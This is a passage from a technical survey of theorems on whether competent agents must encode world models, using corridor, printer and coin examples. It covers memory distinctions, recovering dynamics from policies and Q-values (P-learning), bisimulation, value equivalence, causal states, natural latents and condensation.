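But requiring the agent to report its predictions limits which agents the theorems cover. A robot vacuum cleaner has no output for predictions, and a private commitment to one makes no difference to how well it cleans. Requiring the agent to report competently is an additional assumption, and it is very close to the conclusion, since an agent that reliably answers questions about what will happen can predict. The theorems apply to ordinary behaviour only if ordinary tasks force choices equivalent to these reports.

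### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi's theorem about memory is more informative about the inside of the agent. The agent's memory can be any summary of its history, provided that the agent's reports depend on the history only through that summary. In the corridor, the histories "0, left, FAIL" and "0, right, FAIL" end with the same observation, but the test "move left, and the sensor then reads −1 or −2" succeeds with probability 0.76 after the first and 0.11 after the second.

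If both histories leave the memory in the same state, the agent must predict success with the same probability q after each. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after one history and q after the other, so its average error is ½ for any q. Since both bets are clear, its average failure rate on them is at least one third.

The theorem extends this argument to a whole distribution of pairs of histories and tests. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen pair shares a memory state *and* that a randomly chosen test calls for opposite, clear bets after the two histories. Then

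A ≤ 2δ̄/c,

where c is 2/3 if "clear" has the same meaning as above. For an average failure rate of 0.05, A is at most 0.15. If half the tests separate each pair, the agent can confuse at most 30% of the pairs. If only one test in ten does, the bound allows the agent to confuse them all.

Because the two histories end with the same observation, the agent can't tell them apart from its current input and has to store the difference in memory. This is a stronger claim than one about what an outsider could compute from the policy. However, the theorem doesn't require the memory to contain a belief state. A complete recording of the past would be enough, and so would arbitrary labels. The memory may also merge two histories when a test has probability 0.6 after one and 0.7 after the other, because the best report is the same in both cases.

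Nayebi draws further conclusions that sound stronger than they are. If the tests fall into several groups, the memory must keep the distinctions that each group needs, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity". A single memory that kept all the distinctions mixed together would also meet this condition, so the condition doesn't imply separate modules. If a hidden condition such as a food shortage reverses the best bet, the memory must also differ depending on whether that condition is present. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about feelings. The mathematics requires only that the memory differ where a tested bet reverses, which is a much weaker requirement than having a single lasting variable that affects everything the agent does.

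### Goals that name hidden states

Cifuentes proves that an outsider can recover the hidden transition probabilities, with the same error bound as for agents that randomise in a fully observed environment. This does not contradict the example of the fairground machines, because Cifuentes's goals refer to the true states, not to what the agent observes. An outsider can ask the agent to bet on how many of ten presses *in state A* will win. "More than seven" is certain to win in the version where A always wins, and "at most seven" wins about 95% of the time in the other version, so a competent agent must bet differently in the two.

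As in the corridor, the agent can act at random once it has placed the bet. Cifuentes needs randomness here because an agent that follows a fixed rule based on the current observation can get stuck. In one of his examples, two states look alike and the agent needs both of its actions to get through them to a third. If it always takes the same action for the same observation, it never reaches the third state, but it eventually will if it moves at random.

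Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is "somewhat counterintuitive", since it holds even when every state produces the same observation. The two fairground machines generate identical experience, so an agent that had learned only from the display would have no basis for choosing between the bets. To become competent at such goals, it would need luck or information from elsewhere, like the satnav that had data only from ordinary days. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden dynamics. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an outsider could then recover.

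Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, try to recover the observation dynamics instead. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment with hidden states and, usually, rewards.) They assume that the environment returns to its starting condition after each episode, so the outsider can recreate a history and question the agent again from the same point. They conclude that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of its future observations.

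Recreating a history exactly can take a very long time. If each of ten observations has two equally likely outcomes, only about one attempt in a thousand reproduces all ten. Goyal and Yadav therefore also accept histories that lead to approximately the same belief state. They report that this exponentially reduces the number of samples needed and adds only a small, bounded error.

### Working out which environment one is in

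The satnav received a description of every change to the traffic. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives no such description. The agent sees its position but not which of several *domains* it is in, where a domain is a set of transition probabilities that stays fixed for the episode. It can learn about the domain only from experience. In the corridor, for instance, it might have to use its own successes and failures to work out which motor is more reliable.

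Their first theorem concerns a state where two domains call for different actions, and it uses ordinary actions instead of reports. Suppose the agent's expected reward is within ε of the best possible in each domain. Let ρ be the least probability with which a near-optimal agent reaches this state at the relevant time, D the discount on rewards at that time, and g the amount by which the right actions beat the others. Then the agent takes a wrong action there with probability at most

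η = ε/(ρDg).

The right actions in one domain are wrong in the other, so the agent's memory has to differ between them. The *total variation distance* measures this difference, and is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between the memory distributions in the two domains is at least 1 minus the sum of the two values of η. For example, it is at least 0.8 when the agent always reaches the state, g is 1, ε is 0.1 and there is no discount.

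Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach, but in one of the two domains the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. They trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each and repeated the training eight times. These are the average success rates:

| Agent | Success rate |
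|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Last three observations and two actions | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its previous action | 0.78 |
| No memory, given the domain | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, given the domain | 0.78 |

Memory clearly helps, but the score of 0.19 without it partly reflects a failure of training, since an agent without memory could succeed half the time by always trying "up". The recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, also seem to have been hard to train, since one reached only 0.78 when given the domain.

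The researchers then used a linear classifier to predict the domain from each agent's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was 48% for all four agents that had not been given the domain, no better than chance. After an agent entered an arm and came back, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for the agents with memory but was 50% for the one without. This is direct evidence that the agents with memory internally represented which domain they were in once they had a chance to learn it.

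However, the experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, which takes the correct arm straight away because it is specific to that domain. An agent in ForkWorld has no evidence about its domain until it has tried an arm, so it can't come close enough to the best policy in both domains. The theorem applies only where the evidence comes before the decision, as it would if a bend in the corridor forced the agent to move up or down before the fork.

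Yamin and colleagues' second theorem recovers transition probabilities from an agent's memory. It assumes that the memory is sufficient to estimate the value of every action for a family of *probe goals*, which depend only on the next state. If a probe goal gives a reward of 1 only for arriving at a particular position, the value of an action is the probability that it leads there. A memory sufficient to estimate these values therefore contains the transition probabilities, up to a corresponding error. The theorem is correct, but it assumes most of what it concludes, and an agent can be competent at its ordinary goals without meeting that assumption. In ForkWorld, a second network that predicted the next position from a recurrent agent's memory and action was wrong 17% of the time at the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, both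 error rates were 28%.

Only Cifuentes's theorem recovers hidden dynamics in the full sense, and it depends on goals that name the hidden states:

| Result | Main assumptions | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi, reports on tests | Low average failure rate; tests that call for clear and opposite bets | Memory distinctions |
| Nayebi, lottery tickets | Low average failure rate across many ticket values | Probabilities of the tested observations |
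| Nayebi, linear updates | Very low average failure rate; a finite set of core tests; several suitable histories | Observation dynamics |
| Cifuentes | Failure rate below ½ on every goal up to some depth; goals that name hidden states | Hidden dynamics |
| Goyal and Yadav | Optimality for a rich class of goals; episodes that reset | Observation dynamics |
| Yamin and colleagues, first theorem | Near-optimality in every domain; a shared state that calls for different actions | Memory distinctions |
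| Yamin and colleagues, second theorem | Memory sufficient to value probe goals | Transition probabilities of the visible state in the current domain |

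## How much optimal actions and values reveal about the environment

Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes an agent that is competent at a very large family of goals. Most agents train on far fewer tasks, so it also matters how much an outsider can learn about the environment from an agent that is optimal for a single reward, and how much each further reward adds. This depends on what the rewards can refer to, and on whether the outsider sees only the agent's choices or also its estimates of how good each choice is. From here on, we assume the agent always sees the state.

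### What a controller gains from information

An early measure of this kind comes from Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compare a controller that observes a system before acting with one that acts blindly. As in the good regulator theorem, success means low entropy. Let X be the system's state and C the controller's action. Their *mutual information*, I(X; C), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The entropy that an observing controller can remove satisfies

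ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_open is the most that a blind controller can remove, whatever the starting distribution.

The reason is that observing the system reduces uncertainty about it by I(X; C) on average. The controller then acts on the remaining uncertainty, and its action can't remove more than it could if a blind controller had chosen it.

For example, suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the only control is a button that toggles it. Pressing the button blindly leaves one bit of entropy, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees the lamp can always turn it off, which removes one bit of entropy and requires one bit of information. If the controller misreads the lamp 10% of the time, it has 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy. But if there is also an "off" button, a blind controller can remove the whole bit by always pressing it,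 which is again a constant policy and requires no information.

Touchette and Lloyd also apply the bound to chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow. If every available action doubles the range of possible states, the controller needs at least one bit of information per action to stop the uncertainty from growing.

An outsider can use the bound to infer from a controller's success the minimum amount of information it has about the lamp's present state, but not about what the button does. The bound also covers only a single action, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports similar results for repeated actions.

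### One reward

Harwood, Faustino and Altair measure information about the transition probabilities themselves in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their outsider knows that the environment has n states and m actions, but not what the actions do, and starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The outsider then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward that depends only on the state. The policy doesn't randomise and depends only on the present state, so there are mⁿ candidates. They prove that the outsider gains exactly

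n log₂ m bits.

In an environment of the corridor's size (n = 5, m = 2), the optimal policy provides 5 bits of information. The 50 transition probabilities form ten rows that each sum to 1, leaving 40 unknown numbers. Five bits narrow the possibilities to 1/32 of their original volume, a small reduction in 40 dimensions. The gap is wider in larger environments. With 100 states and four actions, the policy provides 200 bits about 39,600 unknown numbers.

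An optimal policy reveals the same amount about the environment whatever the reward is. Suppose two policies differ only at −1, where one chooses left and the other right. Exchanging the effects of the two actions at −1 makes each policy behave as the other did, so an environment where the first was optimal becomes one where the second is. This exchange doesn't change the volume of a set of environments. The same argument works for any two policies, so each of the 32 is optimal in an equal share of the environments.

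The reward affects which facts the outsider learns, but it changes the number of bits learned only if policies tie. With a constant reward, every policy is optimal and the outsider learns nothing. With any other reward, ties have probability zero. This is because the difference between two policies' values is a smooth enough function of the transition probabilities that it must be zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, and it can't be zero everywhere because one can always construct an environment in which one policy does better. The result holds whether the agent discounts future rewards, averages them over time or (with a minor condition) adds them up over a fixed number of steps.

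An outsider who already knows the corridor's layout learns less from the agent's policy. Suppose the agent again gets one point for every step spent at 0, and hardly discounts future points. With p_L = 0.6 and p_R = 0.8, it takes the nearer exit from −2 and 2, and walks back from −1 and 1. At 0 it moves left, because a left move is more likely to fail and leave it where it is. From these five choices, the outsider can conclude only that p_R lies between p_L and 2p_L. If the outsider initially considered all values from 0 to 1 equally likely for each probability, this is one of four equally likely cases, so the policy provides 2 bits. Harwood and colleagues show that a policy can provide at most n log₂ m bits, whatever the outsider's initial beliefs. They prove that it provides the full amount if relabelling the actions would not change those beliefs, but knowing the layout breaks this symmetry.

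### Every reward of a given kind

Five bits are too few to determine a model, so the outsider needs to know the optimal actions for more rewards. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) assumes that the outsider knows the optimal actions for *every* reward of a given kind, and works out which environments the outsider still can't tell apart. The agent discounts future rewards by a known factor γ at each step.

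Consider a printer that is either working or jammed. Each day its owner can service it or leave it alone. These are three possible printers:

| Today | Works tomorrow: printer A | Printer B | Printer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed, left alone | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Jammed, serviced | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Working, left alone | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Working, serviced | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose first that rewards depend only on the state. If a working printer earns more than a jammed one, the owner should always service it, and if a jammed one earns more, the owner should always leave it alone. This is true of all three printers, and of any other that is more likely to work after being serviced than after being left alone, whether or not it was jammed. An outsider who knew the best choices for every state reward would learn no more than from a single one. With more than two states, different rewards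 can be used to test different comparisons. Batra proves that, in general, state rewards can't be used to distinguish two environments exactly when each policy is optimal for the same set of state rewards in both. This can be checked in a finite number of steps, but he doesn't have a formula that generates all the indistinguishable environments.

If rewards can also depend on the action, the outsider can charge for a service. Suppose a day that starts with the printer working is worth £10 and γ is 0.9. The owner of a jammed printer C would pay up to £1.41 for a service, while the owner of a jammed A or B would pay up to £6.55. By varying the price, the outsider can find out how much better one action is than another. Batra proves that rewards of this kind determine every such comparison, even for policies that aren't optimal.

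But no reward on states and actions can distinguish printer A from printer B. B is the same as A except that every chance of working tomorrow is 0.1 higher. Whatever the rewards, this difference changes the value of a working printer and the value of a jammed one by the same amount, so it never changes which action is best.

More generally, let P(s, a) be the row of transition probabilities for action a in state s. The environments that give the same optimal actions are exactly those whose rows have the form

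P′(s, a) = [P(s, a) + (1/γ) e_s(L − I)] L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each add up to 1, provided that no probability comes out negative. Here I is the identity matrix and e_s is a row with 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere. The matrix L converts the value of each state in the first environment into its value in the second. If all the transition probabilities are positive, this family has n(n − 1) dimensions, out of mn(n − 1) for all environments. In such an environment with five states and two actions, 20 of the 40 dimensions remain undetermined.

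The ambiguity nearly disappears if rewards can also depend on the next state. Suppose the owner gains £1 if a jammed printer works the day after a service, loses £1 if it doesn't, and gets nothing otherwise. This is a fair bet for printer A, so servicing it and leaving it alone are equally good, but the odds favour the owner for printer B, so the owner should service every jam. Batra uses bets like this to prove that next-state rewards determine every row of transition probabilities at any state with at least two actions. This condition holds for all 50 of the corridor's probabilities.

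If a state has only one action, its row of transition probabilities can remain hidden only if rewarding visits to that state would never change which actions are optimal in any state. In one example, the only other state has two actions with identical effects, so the choice between them never matters.

This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' result that next-step goals reveal no transition probabilities. The outsider can vary the size of a reward until the agent is indifferent, whereas a next-step goal can only be achieved or not.

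These results are exact, but they assume that the outsider knows the optimal actions for infinitely many rewards. How much the outsider could learn about the environment from a finite set of rewards, or from a nearly optimal agent, remains an open question.

### Solving for the environment

Many agents trained by reward also store *Q-values*. The Q-value Q_g(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show that Q-values can reveal the environment's transition probabilities even if the rewards depend only on states.

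The Bellman equation says that an action's value is the average, over possible next states, of the reward on arrival plus the discounted value of being there:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′)].

V_g(s′) is the value of state s′, which the outsider can calculate from the Q-values and the policy. An agent normally uses this equation to learn Q-values from experience. Letcher and colleagues instead take the Q-values as given and solve for P. If the outsider knows the rewards, everything in the square brackets is known, so each goal gives one linear equation in the transition probabilities.

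For example, suppose the corridor agent always moves right, gets one point when it first reaches 2, and then stops. Let γ be 0.9 and p_R be 0.8. Its Q-value for moving right from 0 is 0.857. The number in the brackets is 0.878 if it arrives at 1 and 0.771 if it stays at 0. An outsider who knows the layout can therefore write

0.857 = 0.878 p_R + 0.771 (1 − p_R),

which gives p_R = 0.8, apart from rounding. The solution is sensitive to errors. If the agent overestimated the value of moving right from 0 by 0.01, the outsider would put p_R at about 0.88.

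An outsider who didn't know the layout would have five unknown probabilities for each state and action, so they would need five goals that give independent equations. (Four are enough if the outsider also uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1.) Letcher and colleagues prove that in an environment with n states, n goals are enough for almost every choice of rewards. With fewer, the equations usually have many solutions. Adding other policies or discount factors doesn't generally help. For any n of at least four, they construct environments that can't be identified from the Q-values for a single reward, even given the values for every policy and discount factor.

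If the environment has no randomness, one goal is usually enough. Each action leads to a single state, so the outsider only has to find the state whose bracketed number matches the Q-value. This fails if two states have the same number. For example, in a maze with a reward only at the exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the Q-value doesn't show which one an action leads to. Adding a little random noise to the rewards almost always breaks such ties.

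Values reveal more than choices because they include amounts that all the options share. The owner of printer B expects more working days than the owner of printer A, and the Q-values include this difference even though it never affects what either owner should do.

The method also doesn't require the agent to be competent. If the Q-values are wrong, the outsider may still recover a unique model, but it will describe the environment that fits those values, not the real one. That model is closer to a description of what the agent "believes" than anything the outsider can infer from a policy and an assumption of competence. It still doesn't show that the agent represents transition probabilities, because the outsider calculates them from the agent's Q-values.

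### P-learning

Large environments have too many equations to solve directly, so Letcher and colleagues use a procedure called *P-learning*. It starts with a guess at the transition probabilities, measures how far the agent's Q-values are from satisfying the Bellman equation under that guess, and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce the error. For a finite table of probabilities, they prove that this converges to the solution closest to the initial guess, so anything the Q-values leave undetermined comes from that guess.

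The first test of P-learning used FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms. Recovering a nearly perfect model took one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

They also ran tests in deterministic environments with continuous states, repeating the training ten times. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. They trained agents on only four target positions, far fewer than their theorems require. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered model was only 0.00012. This is probably because training makes the Q-values consistent with each other by adjusting them to satisfy the Bellman equation on real transitions. P-learning relies on this consistency, which Q-values can have even when they are too high or too low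 overall.

The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These policies were nearly optimal in the real simulator for three unfamiliar goals: a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular pair of joint speeds. The original agents had never received a reward for speed. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98).

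In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. An agent trained on four target positions yielded a model with an error of 0.0067. Policies trained in this model did well on new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. A second agent, trained on four target speeds, yielded a model that differed from the first by 0.00017, about 1/42 of the models' error of 0.0072 relative to the true dynamics.

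Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. It also means that the two models make nearly the same mistakes. Some of these mistakes could come from P-learning, which used the same procedure to fill in whatever the values didn't determine. In Reacher, the models got better as the agents did, which suggests that the agent's values matter too. The experiments don't show how much of the accuracy comes from the agent and how much from the procedure. They also leave out environments with hidden states and agents that don't learn Q-values.

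An observer who sees only an agent's choices can therefore expect to identify a single model of the environment only if the agent's rewards depend on what follows a particular action, as they do with next-state rewards and Richens and colleagues' repeated bets. If rewards depend only on states, or on states and actions, the choices are generally consistent with more than one model, no matter how many such rewards the agent can maximise. Accurate values for enough state rewards do determine the model, but the observer has to look inside the agent to read them.

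## Abstraction and when two models share the same concepts

The theorems so far assume that the outsider already knows what the states or variables are. Levine asks whose variables a recovered model should be expressed in, and whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that we cannot express. These questions arise because no agent models every detail. A satnav, for example, can predict traffic jams without representing each car's colour. An *abstraction* is a coarser description that drops detail but keeps what is needed to answer some set of questions. Several formal criteria specify which details an agent may drop, and some also imply that different agents will drop the same ones.

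### Merging states

The strictest criterion is *bisimulation*, which comes from the study of computer programs that run side by side. An observer divides the states into groups, and two conditions must hold for any two states s and t in the same group. They must count equally towards the task, for instance by earning the same reward. And every action a must give them the same chance of moving into each group G:

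Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a), where both sums run over the states s′ in G.

An agent can then forget which state in the group it is in. Without the first condition, the observer could put every state into a single group, and the model would not distinguish between any of them.

Suppose the corridor's two motors are equally reliable (p_L = p_R = p) and the agent has the exit goal (reach either end, then be in the middle on the next step). The observer has to distinguish the ends, the middle and the remaining positions. The corridor is now mirror-symmetric, but bisimulation still merges no positions, because a left move from −2 is an exit while a left move from 2 leads back inside.

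A *homomorphism* of decision processes, an idea that Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto developed in the early 2000s, also lets the observer rename the actions separately in each state. If "left" means "outward" in the left half of the corridor and "inward" in the right half, and the reverse holds for "right", mirrored positions behave identically. The five states reduce to three:

| State | Outward move | Inward move |
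|---|---|---|
| Middle (0) | To a side with probability p | To a side with probability p |
| Side (−1 or 1) | To an end with probability p | To the middle with probability p |
| End (−2 or 2) | To the middle with probability p | To a side with probability p |

A failed move leaves the agent where it is. An optimal policy for the small process is still optimal when translated back into the large one. Here, always moving outward achieves the exit goal with probability p.

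A less demanding task allows a smaller model. If all that matters is whether the agent is at 0, two states are enough, because from every other position one move leads to 0 with probability p and the other never does.

Exact merging is fragile. With the original values of 0.6 and 0.8, the two ends no longer match, because their exits succeed at different rates. An agent that merged them anyway and used 0.7 for both would consider the exits equally good. It might then pick the left one and succeed with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, a relative shortfall (failure rate) of 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. Later researchers therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance between states that bounds the difference in their values.

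### Keeping only what affects value

Bisimulation requires the right probability of reaching each group. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Christopher Grimm and colleagues, 2020) drops this requirement. When an agent plans, it uses its model to calculate the average value of the states an action might lead to. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and set of value functions, if they produce the same result in this calculation for every policy and value function in those sets.

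Suppose the agent values the middle of the corridor at 10, the sides at 5 and the ends at 0. With p_R = 0.8, a right move from 0 has an average value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. A badly wrong model, in which the agent stays at 0 with probability 0.6 and jumps straight to 2 with probability 0.4, also gives 6. An agent that used only this value function would therefore lose nothing by relying on that model for this move. A second value function, worth 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere, shows the error, because the true average is 0.8 and the model gives 0.

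Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model remains. Letcher and colleagues' method depends on the same fact, since each goal they add rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues use the principle to explain why programs such as MuZero succeed. MuZero learned Go, chess and Atari games with a model trained to predict only rewards, values and its own choice of moves. Such a model can be excellent for planning even if it doesn't approximate the environment's transition probabilities.

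Value equivalence is a poor basis for shared concepts because the details an agent can leave out of its model depend on what it values. Two agents with different goals could both plan perfectly with models that have little in common.

### Histories that predict the same future

Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of work by the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young in the 1980s, ignores goals and keeps everything that helps with prediction. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. (The name is misleading, because the definition involves no interventions.)

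The fairground machine's display reads READY, then WIN or LOSE, then READY again. If a player presses the button every time it reads READY, histories ending in WIN and histories ending in LOSE give the same predictions about the future, so they share a causal state. Histories ending in READY form the only other causal state. These states are defined from the histories alone, without using the machine's hidden states, A and B. Storing the causal state takes one bit, while storing the last word on the display takes 1.5 bits on average.

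Causal states provide the smallest exact predictor. If a summary of the past were the same for two histories in different causal states, its predictions would be wrong for at least one of them. Every exact predictor must therefore distinguish all the causal states, and the smallest one makes no further distinctions. If futures include the agent's possible actions, two histories share a causal state when they have the same predictive state.

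This exactness can require a lot of memory. If a coin has an unknown bias, each of the 501 possible numbers of heads in 500 flips gives a slightly different prediction for the next flip. An exact predictor has to distinguish all 501, though many of the differences are too small to matter.

Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that need to get only the clear cases right. As before, the agents bet on whether tests will succeed. Each history has a profile that records, for every test, whether success is clearly likely (at least 0.75, say), clearly unlikely (at most 0.25) or neither. Two agents' memories must then agree up to relabelling, so that each memory state of one corresponds to exactly one of the other's. This holds if

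- both agents face the same histories and tests, and their regret can be made as small as one likes;
- neither agent's memory separates histories with the same profile;
- whenever two profiles differ, the agents have some chance of facing a test that calls for opposite, clear bets.

Low regret prevents each agent from merging histories with different profiles, and the second condition prevents it from separating histories with the same profile. Both agents' memories therefore divide the histories exactly as the profiles do.

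In the corridor with the unreliable sensor, one test had a success probability of 0.76 after "0, left, FAIL" and 0.11 after "0, right, FAIL". Both are clear cases. If the probability after a third history were 0.6, that history's profile would differ from the other two, but this test would not give a clear bet after it. Unless other tests did, the last condition would fail and the result would not apply.

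Nayebi suggests that this result could help explain why artificial networks and brains develop similar representations. But half of the argument depends on the second condition, which Nayebi assumes. Low regret alone doesn't require an agent to discard anything. Two agents can also agree up to relabelling without having similar patterns of internal activity.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies agreement between agents that may store far more than they need. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain the observations with different *latent variables*, which are quantities they infer rather than observe. The paper examines when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

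They propose two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine the temperature quite precisely from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one portion by examining another some distance away.

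If Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but Alice's variable can still be computed from either one. The two results are independent and always equal, which is possible only if neither varies, so Alice's variable must have a single value for each value of Bob's.

Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every possible Bob. Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. Alice's variable would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable would have to be a function of X₂ as well. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable determines the other's.

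Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also define errors in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the entropy that remains in Λ once only one observation is known (taking the worse of the two). If ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's variable and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's, then

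H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

### Two batches of coin flips

Let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 500 flips of the same coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each batch carries about 3.4 bits of information about the other. The coin's exact bias accounts for all of this shared information, so it is a perfect mediator. But 500 flips of a roughly fair coin leave its bias uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so neither batch determines the bias exactly.

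Alice can reduce the redundancy error by rounding the bias, at the cost of a larger mediation error. These are approximate values in bits, and the last column assumes that Bob's variable is a perfect mediator:

| Alice's variable | Entropy | Mediation error | Redundancy error | Bound on H(Λ_Alice given Λ_Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which half of the scale the bias is in | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
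| Which tenth | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Which hundredth | 6.6 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

The first variable is easy to translate but leaves out most of what the batches share, while the third leaves out almost nothing but has a nearly useless guarantee. Tenths are a reasonable compromise, because Bob's variable is then guaranteed to provide at least 2.4 of the 3.3 bits in Alice's.

Longer batches don't remove this trade-off. With 2,000 flips in each batch, Alice could make her ranges half as wide, but both errors would stay about the same. The errors shrink only relative to the total information in her variable, so the bias of a coin is an approximate natural latent only in that sense.

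Wentworth and Lorell work out a similar case with batches of 1,000 flips, in which the variable is whether the first batch contains more heads or more tails. The second batch predicts this with an error of 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias must determine it to within about 0.12 bits.

Alice has to group the flips into batches because a single flip reveals little about the bias. If she treated every flip as a separate observation, redundancy would fail badly. The theorem applies to Bob only if he divides the observations the same way.

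A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either of them. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and that translation could be very hard to find or compute.

Wentworth and Lorell hope the theorem will help people understand the concepts of AI systems. A system that predicts much better than people do would disagree with them about some observations, but the theorem requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂. People could therefore use it for the parts of the world that they and the system predict equally well, though these may not be the parts where they most need the system's help.

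### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observations share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows for many concepts, each relevant to only some of the observations. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compares the theory to organising the notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimise the total amount of text the clerk fetches.

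If two notebooks repeat the same material, the clerk fetches it twice for a visitor who asks about both topics. If one notebook contains everything, the clerk has to fetch all of it for every question. The best arrangement is to keep shared material in its own notebook, tagged with exactly the questions it bears on.

In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The latent variables tagged with a question must together determine its answer. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of all latent variables tagged with at least one of them, where each entropy is conditional on the latent variables that have all of its tags plus at least one more. This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set of questions, the condensation is *perfect*.

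*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a coin toss selects a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from two options, "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The best arrangement stores the topic once, tagged with all three words, and adds one bit for each word. Looking up the first two words then takes 3 bits, which is exactly their joint entropy. Storing each word in full would take 4 bits, because the topic would be stored twice. Tagging the topic with only the second and third words would also take 4, since the first word would need its own copy of the topic.

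Eisenstat proves that perfect condensations of the same variables must agree. For any set of tags, the latent variables with at least those tags in one condensation together determine those in the other, and vice versa. An approximate version covers nearly perfect condensations.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that one can turn any natural latent into a condensation with a single shared variable. In the exact case, the agreement between natural latents is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. They also apply condensation to 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has a separate variable for the centre of each group and each cluster, and tags each variable only with the points it affects.

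A perfect condensation requires every latent variable to be recoverable from any one of the answers it helps to determine. The word "cat" reveals its topic by itself, but a single point reveals only roughly where its cluster is centred. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) proposes a weaker requirement, that each variable be recoverable from a large enough number of those answers together. In its main example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a collection of biased dice. Given enough observations, the biases of the dice should be nearly unique as latent variables. The agenda describes this example as artificial and calls for better ones.

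It also describes a case where concepts match less neatly. Suppose two people summarise a long random walk by recording its position at a few times, and then fill in the details between those times. If they choose different times, each variable in one summary will depend on a small number of variables in the other, rather than corresponding to exactly one. This may be a better description of how people's concepts relate than exact translation.

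Demski points out that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect. The theory counts the effort of fetching information but not of computing with it. It also assumes that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, an assumption that is hard to justify except by the theorems that follow from it.

### How well the conditions fit real data

These theorems support parts of Wentworth's broader claim, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts.

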